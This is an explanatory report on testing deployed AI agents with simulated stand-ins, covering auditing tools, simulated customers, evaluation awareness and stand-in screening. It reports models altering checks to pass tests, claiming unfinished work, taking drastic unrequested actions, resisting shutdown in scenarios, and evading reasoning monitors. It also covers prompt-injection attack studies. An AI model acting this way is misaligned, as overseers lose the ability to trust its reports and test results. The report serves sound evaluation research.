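Most outside testers don't have 120,000 recorded sessions, but Dish, the software for testing coding agents described earlier, doesn't need any. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes how the software builds on Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model tests another model by inventing its whole situation, including the system prompt and the tools. In Dish, a real coding scaffold supplies the system prompt and the tools instead. Dish has built-in support for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

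The auditor still plays the user and writes the tool results. A few tools, such as the agent's to-do list, run normally, because they only help the agent keep track of its work. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, which is useful when a scenario almost produces a failure.

The real prompt and tool definitions make the test look more like ordinary coding work, but the auditor still has to invent the files. If the agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, the auditor has to include the edit in the second result. Liu and colleagues' results suggest the auditor will sometimes get this wrong. A tester should therefore reread the tool results in any transcript that contains a failure, and check that the agent wasn't reacting to a contradiction in them.

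Meridian Labs recommends Petri for testing a specific hypothesis under controlled conditions, and Dish for finding out how a model behaves inside its production scaffold. Dish's built-in scaffolds are all for coding, so the shop's tester would have to add the refund agent's scaffold before using it. Anthropic has also taken an approach between these two, giving Petri's auditor a collection of real system prompts and tool definitions so that it doesn't have to make them up.

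### Environment blueprints

An auditor that invents a situation from a short description will invent a different one each time. Suppose the description is "a customer pressures a refund agent to exceed its limit". In one run the customer may have a genuine complaint and a $120 order, and in the next a forged receipt and a $900 order. If the agent overpays in only one of the two, the tester can't tell whether the agent is unpredictable or the forged receipt changed its behavior.

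An environment blueprint specifies the files, the system prompt, the tools and the simulated user's character in advance, and includes a test plan for the auditor. The auditor therefore doesn't have to design the environment while deciding how to probe the agent.

Language models can write the blueprints too. The method's developers had several models suggest scenarios. One of those models then turned each suggestion into a story of one or two pages, and a reviewing model checked the story for realism and coherence. The pipeline converted the story into a full specification. A person can read the story before it is converted, which is much easier than checking the specification.

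The researchers tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for signs that it would sabotage code. They ran 160 tests in all, with each of 16 scenarios run five times with blueprints and five times with only a short summary. With blueprints, the five runs of a scenario had the same folders and very similar files. Without them, the agent's task, its opportunity for sabotage and how much the auditor pressured it all changed from run to run.

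Neither version found a clear case of sabotage, so the experiment can't show which is better at catching it. Without a blueprint, false alarms often happened because the auditor nudged the model towards sabotage. With one, the suspicious behaviour more often came from the model's own choices, although the auditor sometimes ignored its instructions and nudged the model anyway.

Runs from the same blueprint can still differ, because the auditor writes tool results as the test goes along and the agent can take a different path each time. That variation is worth measuring. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs of a certain scenario, five runs have only a 23% chance of catching it, and a tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance. Repeating a scenario that often is useful only if the scenario stays the same across runs.

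### Simulated users

The customer is often the hardest part of the refund agent's environment to simulate. Language models can easily write a complaint about a kettle, but real customers are careless, impatient and vague in ways that models don't reproduce well.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied carelessness in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*. They took 30 findings from 15 published studies of how people handle security and privacy, then had 12 models play the participants. Each simulated person had an age, sex, education and income, and some also had a life story or a description of their attitude to privacy.

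The simulated people were often too careful. In one of the original studies, people revealed more sensitive information when they could control which of their answers would be published, but some groups of simulated people revealed less. In another study, people were more willing to share information on a website that displayed a link to a privacy policy. But simulated people given a general description of their privacy attitudes gave false information 99 or 100 times out of 100, with or without the link.

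When Li and colleagues wrote descriptions to fit the situation, false answers fell to 21 out of 100 with the link and stayed at 100 without it, much closer to the original finding. But these descriptions made the answers to attitude questions worse. When asked whether they shredded or burned personal documents, 754 of 759 simulated people chose the highest answer, and only one mentioned not having the equipment. With the more general descriptions, 461 chose the highest answer and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

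The study's overall scores are weaker evidence of excessive caution than these examples. The 12 models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, but the scores measure how well the simulations matched published findings, and a mismatch can go in either direction. On the behaviour tests, a group that didn't react to the experiment would score 50. A group in which 70% shared something under one condition and 50% under the other would score only 54, even if real people had done exactly the same, so the average of 56 on these tests is hard to interpret.

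Using a more capable model doesn't reliably fix the problem. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average of the 12 models, about ten points below the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. Prompting four of the models to weigh convenience and effort against risk, as people do in everyday life, raised the average by only 2.55 points.

An overcautious simulated customer can make a test miss failures. Suppose the refund agent copies everything a customer writes into a note that everyone in the warehouse can read. A real customer may paste in a full card number without being asked, and the agent will expose it, but the test won't reveal this if the simulated customer never shares a card number. The tester can add a careless customer to the test, but only if they think of that possibility beforehand.

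In customer service, simulated users are also too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the customer's role in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, then compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, failed 36.4% of tasks with people and as few as 22.2% with a simulated user. A tester relying on the simulated user with the lowest failure rate would therefore underestimate failures by a factor of 1.6.

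The transcripts suggest that this is because simulated customers were easier to deal with. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and simulated customers were less likely to blame the agent. An agent that has to get an order number from an annoyed customer has more chances to make a mistake.

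Zhou and colleagues' participants were paid to play a role, so they may have been more patient than customers with a real problem. The τ-bench scoring is also questionable, because participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures. Both problems make the exact rates uncertain, although the people and the simulators had the same tasks, agent and scoring.

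*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the disparities grew with age. An agent could therefore do well with simulated users but fail a particular group of real ones.

Telling the simulator to be more realistic may not help. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The shop could ask 20 people who don't know how the agent works to request refunds for invented orders, using the copy of the database.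 It could give some of them a weak claim and tell them not to give up easily.

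## Checking whether the model can tell the test from real use

Paid testers and a copied database make a refund test more realistic, but the agent may still recognize that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Beatrice Nolan, 2025) quotes a reply that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave safety researchers: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

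Evaluation awareness can spoil a test even when it uses exactly the model the shop has deployed. Suppose the refund agent accepts a forged manager's note in 10% of chats when it suspects nothing, and never accepts one when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 5% of real chats and 80% of test chats, it pays out in 9.5% of real chats but only 2% of test chats. The test underestimates the real rate by a factor of 4.75, and running more test chats would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

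The error in the test's prediction depends on how much more often the model is suspicious in tests than in real use, and on how much suspicion changes what it does. Noticing a test causes no error if the agent behaves the same either way. The test could also overstate failures, if an agent that decides the money is imaginary becomes careless with it. Researchers know much more about how often models can recognise tests than about what they do differently as a result.

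### Three ways to measure recognition

The most direct method is to have a second model read the tested model's reasoning and replies, flagging remarks such as "this customer is probably part of a test". This misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down, and outsiders can't always read the reasoning. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, could always read Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning, but got only summaries for Claude Opus 4.8 and sometimes nothing for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

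Models occasionally mention that they might be in a test when responding to real users' messages, too. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave two Claude models the opening messages of real conversations in which people had made harmful requests. The models mentioned the possibility of a test about 1% of the time.

A broader version of this measure counts what OpenAI calls metagaming. A model metagames when it reasons about how somebody will grade or supervise it. Metagaming is easier to score because the monitor doesn't have to decide whether the model believes it is in a test.

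The second method is to show a judge, often a fresh copy of the tested model, a finished transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. This can reveal that a test is recognisable even if the model never said so. But a judge that called everything a test would get every test right, so the result is meaningless without the same judge's error rate on real conversations. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), it confidently marked some real coding sessions as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, so a modest improvement in realism might not show up.

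The judge also has an easier task than the agent had. It is given the whole transcript and a question indicating that the transcript may come from a test. The agent had to act partway through, and the possibility of a test may never have come up in its reasoning.

The third measure is the realism win rate, described earlier for tool simulators. Kissane and colleagues paired each test transcript with 25 or 30 real ones. The judge must choose one transcript from each pair, so it can't call everything a test. The win rate also varied more smoothly than the ratings, which made it more useful for improving a test step by step.

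This method's results depend heavily on which real transcripts the tester uses. If they all show routine coding and the test involves blackmail, the judge can identify the real transcript just by picking the less dramatic one. Kissane and colleagues found this bias when they paired real transcripts with each other. Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge real conversations to be tests when they contained harmful requests, and Gemini 3 Pro did so less. A judge might therefore pick a test about fraud as the real conversation less than 50% of the time, even if the test were perfectly realistic. The shop's tester should therefore compare it with real chats in which customers lied.

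Ahlqvist and colleagues treat models' statements that they are being tested as a lower bound on what they notice, and their ability to pick out tests when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. The gap between the two can be very large.

### Replayed conversations compared with conventional tests

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and a range of conventional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged single transcripts, and monitors read the model's reasoning.

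| Conversations | Judge called them tests | Reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test | Reasoning contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
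| AIME, a public maths test | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Two private tests, one of coding and one of question answering, also scored about 99% in the first column. So the judge recognised nearly every conventional test but was no more suspicious of replayed conversations than of real ones. This is the best result any of these studies reports for a stand-in, which is not very surprising because real users wrote the replayed messages.

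Many of the real conversations that the judge mistook for tests seem to have involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, which do look like tests. To recognize conventional tests, the judge relied largely on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A tester can easily remove some of those signs.

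The table also shows that the measures can differ widely. The judge recognised all of the tests for cheating, but GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. Anyone relying on stated awareness alone would have thought these tests fairly convincing. The 100% in the first column means only that a copy of GPT-5.2 could recognise the tests when asked, not that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in every one.

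The comparison somewhat favours replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun. When a new model continues an older model's conversation, the earlier replies might differ from its own in ways that reveal the test. The conversations were also chats, whereas in an agent's replayed session the simulated tool results can reveal that it is a test.

### Giving the auditor real materials

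Testers without real conversations to draw on have to make invented ones more convincing. One early attempt, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), added a filter that sends each of the auditor's actions back for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the scenarios by hand, giving them more specific names and places and removing language that implied nobody was watching. Together, the changes cut Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone cut it by 37.2%, and the rewritten scenarios alone by 21.7%.

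Kissane and colleagues instead gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They tried this on five scenarios in which a coding agent had to fix a bug. In each one, the project's automatic checks included one that no honest fix could pass. The agent could cheat by changing the checks, though the user had asked it not to.

Over 50 audits, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Even after this large improvement, the judge still spotted the test in about two-thirds of pairs. The judge's reasoning suggests why the win rate rose. With real materials, it called transcripts "too clean" much less often, and it also cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase gives the auditor more to keep track of.

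The library contained material closely related to these scenarios, including a real bug from the plotting program Matplotlib. Less relevant codebases worked slightly worse. The shop's tester should be able to get closely related material easily, as long as the shop shares its actual system prompt, tool definitions and some anonymised order records.

Real materials helped much less when the events themselves were suspicious. Researchers call such signs of a test task-driven, because they come from what happens in the scenario, while clumsy users and contradictory files are environment-driven signs. In another scenario, a coding agent received alerts that a new version would soon replace it, and it could stop its own shutdown. Even with the library, the win rate was close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail, without the library, raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it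 only to 19.3%.

A tester can usually fix signs of a test that come from the environment without changing the test's purpose. Signs that come from the task are harder to fix, because the suspicious event is often the thing being tested. For example, to test whether a refund agent pays out on a forged manager's note, the tester has to give it one. Real customers try to cheat shops, so this scenario is less likely to reveal the test than one where an agent finds the script that will shut it down.

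### Realistic messages in an unrealistic conversation

A chat test can't use a real codebase to look realistic, so the obvious thing to improve is the user's writing. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, from Anthropic's research fellowship programme, tried this on five scenarios about sycophancy. The auditor could describe a message and have another model, Llama 3.1 405B, write it. That model had not yet been trained to act as a polite assistant, and it was given many real messages to ChatGPT as examples.

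The opening messages became much more convincing. When the judge saw only the opening message, the win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to an even 50%. But the win rate for whole transcripts didn't improve.

The judge's reasoning cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases with the new tool, down from 21%. It continued to cite the harmful subject matter and the neat storylines, in which the user escalated in orderly steps. When the judge misclassified a real conversation as a test, its reasoning also tended to cite harmful content, but rarely a neat storyline. So the objections to harmful content partly reflect the judge's bias, while the neat storylines seem to be a real defect in the tests.

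A simulated refund customer could have the same defect. If the customer starts with a polite question, then mentions a manager, then produces a forged note and finally threatens to sue, the conversation is following a tester's plan, even if each message sounds natural. A real customer might go quiet for an hour, send a photo of the wrong kettle and ask about an unrelated order.

### Critique refinement and Dish

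Ahlqvist and colleagues wanted a method that would improve every kind of audit and keep improving as testers used more computing power. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next action, which may be a user message or a tool result. A copy of the tested model points out what makes the draft look like a test, and the auditor rewrites it. Another copy picks whichever of the two versions looks more like real use. In the main version, four drafts each go through two rounds of this, and a knockout tournament between the four winners decides which one the auditor uses. The auditor repeats the whole process for each action.

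They also measured the effect of Dish, which runs the tested model inside a real coding scaffold. The table gives realism win rates. The first two columns of figures cover 149 varied scenarios, and the last two cover 12 coding scenarios and reworded versions of them.

| Tested model | All scenarios: ordinary Petri | All scenarios: critique refinement | Coding: ordinary Petri | Coding: Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
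| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but every figure is far below 50%. Combining them on the coding scenarios gave the best result for every model, though GPT-5.5 reached only 9%. Dish's gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

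Dish also left stated awareness roughly unchanged, while critique refinement lowered it. This may be because a real scaffold fixes the system prompt and tools but doesn't change the scenario, and most of these scenarios were dramatic, with chances to escape or pressure to sabotage a competitor.

Drama only partly explains the low win rates. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits with the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, then compared each audit with the original session. Both had the same ordinary task, but for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the better of the two methods still had a win rate below 20%, so the invented surroundings were enough to reveal the test. Williams and colleagues did get coding sessions close to parity, but their simulator could consult the original sessions, and the judge compared only the last part of each session.

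Win rates from different studies aren't comparable. Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, while Ahlqvist and colleagues used whichever model they were testing, and the two studies used different scenarios. A tester who reads that one method scored 32.8% and another 3% can't conclude that the first is ten times as realistic.

The results for critique refinement are also somewhat circular, because copies of the tested model criticised the drafts, chose between them and then judged the finished transcripts. The auditor may have learned what that particular model flags as suspicious, which is useful for fooling that model but isn't quite the same as becoming more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues add that a model trying to mislead its testers could use this role to influence its own test, though they saw no sign of this.

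Critique refinement can also make a test drift from its purpose. A judge's score for how well the GPT-5.5 audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5's feedback caused the drop, because about 9% of its critiques considered the scenario's aim, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. An auditor following such feedback might replace a forged note from a manager with a polite question about delivery times, which would be very realistic but useless for the test. The win rate also rose in scenarios where the audits stayed close to their instructions, so drift doesn't explain the whole gain.

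On about the same budget as critique refinement, an ordinary auditor could take 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches. The worst behaviour it found was worse than anything critique refinement produced on average, but its most realistic attempts reached a win rate of only 18% with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios.

### Whether more realism changes behaviour

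If models behave well mainly because they recognise tests, more realistic tests should reveal more bad behaviour. The evidence for this is mixed.

Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the bug-fixing tasks, although the win rate had risen about sevenfold. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic versions, but the error bars were wide. The experiments were small, and if a model cheats in about 30% of audits, 50 audits per version can reliably detect only changes of around 26 percentage points or more. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that models may change their behaviour only when they are almost certain which situation they are in, and a judge that is right two-thirds of the time is far from that level of certainty.

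With critique refinement, the overall score for concerning behaviour rose somewhat for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. But the realistic audits were also less blatant, more gradual and longer for every model, so we can't conclude from the scores alone that the first three had behaved better earlier because they suspected a test, and that GPT-5.5 hadn't.

The two Claude models did worse under this subtler pressure. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the auditor made them openly, but often went along when a believable boss included them in routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't, and skipped steps that needed approval. A refund agent could fail in both ways, and Opus had more opportunities to do so in the longer audits.

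GPT-5.5's bad scores in the ordinary audits came largely from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documents proving wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to drop the matter and had no person to turn to. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. Its lower score in the realistic audits is therefore weak evidence of whether it had recognised the ordinary audits as tests.

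Anthropic found a related problem in its work on Petri 2.0. Most models misbehaved about as often after the changes, but several took drastic action on their own initiative less often. The transcripts suggested that some had simply missed the opportunity, which now came later and among duller material. Similarly, a refund agent that never opens the attachment with the forged note will get a perfect score without having faced the forgery.

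When a test is made more realistic, the failure rate could change because the model is less suspicious, because the temptation is different, or because the model didn't notice the temptation. Ahlqvist and colleagues mention another study in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced sabotage by Gemini agents to almost nothing. Since both changed, the added realism may not have caused the drop.

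There is some direct evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its decisions. Graders judged that reasoning about tests or oversight had influenced GPT-5.2's choices more often in OpenAI's alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But the graders relied on their reading of the model's reasoning, so they couldn't detect suspicion that the reasoning didn't express.

### What the newest models make harder

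OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its newest models in November, suggests that the problem is growing. According to the highlights in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, while performing similarly on most alignment tests. Even in GPT-6 Astra, the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast.

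Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at spotting them. That may be right, but the scores would also fit a model that behaves as before and comments on tests more often. OpenAI had added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

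The November card also reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model can keep things out of its visible reasoning, a low rate of stated awareness is weak evidence that it can't tell the test from real use.

The shop's tester can at least find out whether obvious signs of a test affect the refund agent. They could write a set of chats that include a forged manager's note, then make two versions of the set that differ only in a few details. In one, the shop is called Example Store and the order number is 12345. In the other, the name, the order number and the customer's history look like the shop's own records. With 200 chats per version, the tester could probably detect the difference if the agent paid out in 3% of chats in one version and 10% in the other.

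If the agent pays out much less often at Example Store, the tester should distrust any result from a test with signs like those. If it pays out equally often in both versions, suspecting a test may not affect this failure, or the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. To find out which, the tester needs to see whether the shop's model can still tell the more realistic version from real chats with dishonest customers.

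## Using a stand-in to find failures and confirming them

A stand-in can help find a deployed system's failures even if it doesn't copy the system faithfully. Doctors use cheap screening tests to decide who needs an expensive one, and a tester can use a stand-in the same way. Scenarios that the stand-in fails point to possible failures in the real system, so the tester then tries them on that system, or on the closest version the tester is allowed to use.

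### Sensitivity and precision

Suppose the tester runs 500 refund scenarios on a stand-in, and the deployed agent's result on each one is also known, though in practice it wouldn't be. The deployed agent would fail 40 of them. The stand-in fails 60, including 24 of those 40.

| | Deployed agent fails | Deployed agent passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in fails | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Stand-in passes | 16 | 424 | 440 |
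| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the stand-in finds, here 24 ÷ 40 = 60%. Precision is the share of the stand-in's failures that are real, here 24 ÷ 60 = 40%. So 36 of the stand-in's 60 failures are false alarms, and it misses 16 real ones.

Before the stand-in is tested, a scenario picked at random has an 8% chance (40 ÷ 500) of making the deployed agent fail. That chance rises to 40% if the stand-in fails the scenario, and falls only to 3.6% (16 ÷ 440) if it passes.

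*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the "false clearance risk", the chance of a real failure after a simulated pass, for agents that control a smart home. The simulator marked all 240 trials with lights as passes, but a camera pointed at the real lamps caught 42 failures, each lasting less than a second. In five of the trials, for example, the agent switched a lamp off and checked it a tenth of a second later, when it was still on. A second simulator never disagreed with the first, so passes from two similar stand-ins may be hardly better evidence than a pass from one.

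High sensitivity alone doesn't show that a stand-in is useful. A stand-in that failed all 500 scenarios would match all of the deployed agent's failures, but its precision would be 8% and the tester would learn nothing. Overall agreement is as misleading here as raw accuracy was for models' forecasts about themselves. A stand-in that passed every scenario would agree with the deployed agent on 92% of them, more than the 89.6% for the stand-in in the table, while finding no failures. It is better to compare a stand-in with random selection. Sixty scenarios picked at random would contain about five real failures.

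Precision also drops when failures are rare. Suppose the deployed agent failed only 40 of 5,000 scenarios, and the stand-in kept the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. It would find 24 failures but raise about 390 false alarms, so precision would be about 6%. This is a good reason to fill a screening test with difficult customers, even though such a test can't measure how often the agent fails.

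In practice, a tester has to estimate the numbers in the table. Running the 60 candidates on the deployed agent gives the precision. To estimate sensitivity, the tester also has to run some of the 440 scenarios that the stand-in passed. This is tedious because nearly all of them will pass on the deployed agent too. A random sample of 44 would contain one or two real failures on average, and nearly one such sample in five would contain none. The resulting estimate is very rough, but the tester can't estimate sensitivity without this step.

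### How often failures recur on other models

Some researchers have run several agents through the same scenarios, which shows how well one model works as a stand-in for another. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, gave six web-browsing agents 630 tasks on copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon. Each task included a planted instruction, and an agent failed if it clicked where the instruction told it to. In the table, the deployed system is GPT-5, which failed 80 tasks (12.7%). The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

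| Stand-in for GPT-5 | Tasks it failed | Failures shared with GPT-5 | Sensitivity | Precision | GPT-5's failure rate after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 72 | 90.0% | 56.2% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 | 88.8% | 26.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 65 | 81.2% | 38.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 | 78.8% | 32.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 4.0% |

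All five would have been useful for screening. DeepSeek found almost as many of GPT-5's failures as Claude did, but only by failing 43% of all tasks, so a tester would have had nearly three false alarms for every real failure.

The result is very different when the roles are reversed, with GPT-5 as the stand-in and DeepSeek as the deployed system. Precision is 88.8%, but sensitivity is only 26.0%. DeepSeek failed 37% of the tasks that GPT-5 passed, which is not much lower than its overall failure rate.

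These figures probably overstate how well the stand-ins predict failures. The planted instructions came in two forms, and one accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures. The other agents also failed much more often on that form. So part of the overlap shows only that a stand-in can identify the riskier kind of scenario, not which individual scenarios will cause a failure. Korgul and colleagues also ran the full set only once.

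A much larger study found the same imbalance between strong and weak models. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) held a public competition in which 464 people tried to mislead agents built on 13 models by hiding instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agents read. They then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two more. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, though there were only 44 such attacks. Of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, 0% worked on Opus and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Competitors could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have made failures look more transferable than they are.

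Models that fail easily tend to make stand-ins that catch more of the deployed agent's failures but raise many false alarms, while robust models make stand-ins whose predictions are more often right but that miss many failures. If the shop lets the tester run hundreds of chats on a copy of its agent, false alarms take little effort to rule out, so the easily fooled model is the better choice. If a manager has to watch every real test, the tester may prefer fewer candidates that are more likely to be real failures.

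### Stand-ins from the same model family

The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same company share more failures as agents. Kim and colleagues found that such models share more wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, which is a reason to expect that they would.

*T-MAP* (2026) collected requests that had led GPT-5.2 to complete a harmful task with its tools, then tried each request five times on other models, counting it as a success if any of the five runs completed the task. The requests succeeded most often on models in GPT-5.2's own family, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. But a model that readily complies with harmful requests will repeat many of another model's failures, regardless of who made it.

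In the web-browsing study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a better stand-in for GPT-5 than GPT-OSS-120B was, even though GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 come from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed fewer tasks overall than GPT-OSS-120B (128 against 171) but shared more of GPT-5's failures (72 against 65).

Attacks that had worked on Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model in the competition that succeeded against Opus more than 10% of the time. That could be because the two models belong to the same family, but Sonnet was also among the most robust models, and attacks that worked on robust models generally carried over better. Attacks that had worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, the third model in the family, succeeded against Opus no more than 10% of the time.

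Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, studied the related question of which model should write the tests. Against an agent based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, tests succeeded 23.8% of the time when written by a model trained from Gemma itself and 29.3% when written by one trained from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. This doesn't settle much because there was only one target, but it is another reason not to choose by model family alone. If a tester has two possible stand-ins, running a few dozen scenarios on both and on the real agent is a better way to choose than going by who made them.

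These results all concern deliberate attacks, and there is less evidence about ordinary mistakes. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 agent runs and found four patterns that recurred across model families: acting before checking the facts, replacing something missing with a plausible alternative, being misled by irrelevant data, and breaking down under complex work. A refund agent that can't find order 4417 and refunds order 4471 instead would fit the second pattern. The study suggests that models share these weaknesses, but it doesn't show that they fail in the same scenarios.

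### Why a clean result shows so little

If a candidate makes the deployed agent fail, the tester has direct evidence of the failure. A candidate that makes several unrelated models fail probably exploits a weakness they share, and the deployed agent may well have the same weakness.

A candidate failure that doesn't recur on the deployed agent is much harder to interpret, because the tester sees the same refusal to pay whatever the reason. The deployed agent may be better at resisting forged notes, or it may have refused by chance on that run. The wording may also have suited only the stand-in's model, in which case a different forged note could still work on the deployed agent.

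A stand-in that passes every scenario is weaker evidence still, because the scenarios may have been too easy. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried a standard fixed attack on six models. It never worked on five of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, and worked 3.6% of the time on the sixth. They then used a model they had trained to write attacks against a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra. Within ten tries per case, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6-Luna, and in 21.8% to 95.4% across the six models. A tester who stopped after the fixed attack would have reported that GPT-6-Luna was safe from this kind of failure.

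The stand-in may also resist attacks only because it is too weak to carry them out. Zhu and Yang tested agents based on Qwen models of different sizes. Only 0.1% of attacks on the smallest succeeded, but it also completed only 10.2% of ordinary tasks. A larger version completed 30.8% of ordinary tasks, and 41.8% of attacks on it succeeded. An agent that can't use the payment tool won't pay a fraudster, so the tester should check that the stand-in can complete legitimate refunds before crediting it with refusing fraudulent ones.

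### Confirming a candidate

The tester should first check that the scenario is fair. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous instruction. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents, requires a task's instructions, environment and scoring to agree before anyone interprets a failure. If the stand-in's policy allows refunds up to $150 but the scoring assumes a limit of $100, a $120 refund is scored as a failure only because of the tester's mistake. The tester should also check the simulated tool results for contradictions.

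The next step is to repeat the run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same model each had worked on, many failed, although those on the Claude and GPT models still worked at least half the time. Five runs will almost always show a failure that happens half the time, but a failure that happens in a tenth of runs needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The tester can therefore use the stand-in's failure rate to make a first estimate of how many runs the real agent will need, though the real agent may fail less often.

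If the failure repeats, the tester should vary the wording. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes a failure case (a single input that produces a wrong result) from a failure mode (a pattern of failures with a common cause). Suppose the stand-in pays $400 after reading a forged manager's note. The tester could write the note in five different ways, change the product and the amount, and include some chats with no note. If the stand-in overpays in most of the chats with a note and none of those without, the note is almost certainly the cause. If it overpays only in response to one exact sentence, the failure may be a quirk of the stand-in, although the agent's own sensitivity to wording can also be a real problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that many models had trouble with reworded instructions, while most handled technical faults well, such as a tool returning an error.

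The tester then restores the real components one at a time, starting with the shop's own model if the stand-in uses a different one. The table continues the forged-note example, with invented results for a stand-in that already uses the shop's model.

| Version tested | Overpaid, out of 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Guessed system prompt, simulated tools | 8 |
| The shop's real system prompt added | 7 |
| The shop's scaffold and a copy of its order database added | 7 |
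| The shop's filters added | 0 |

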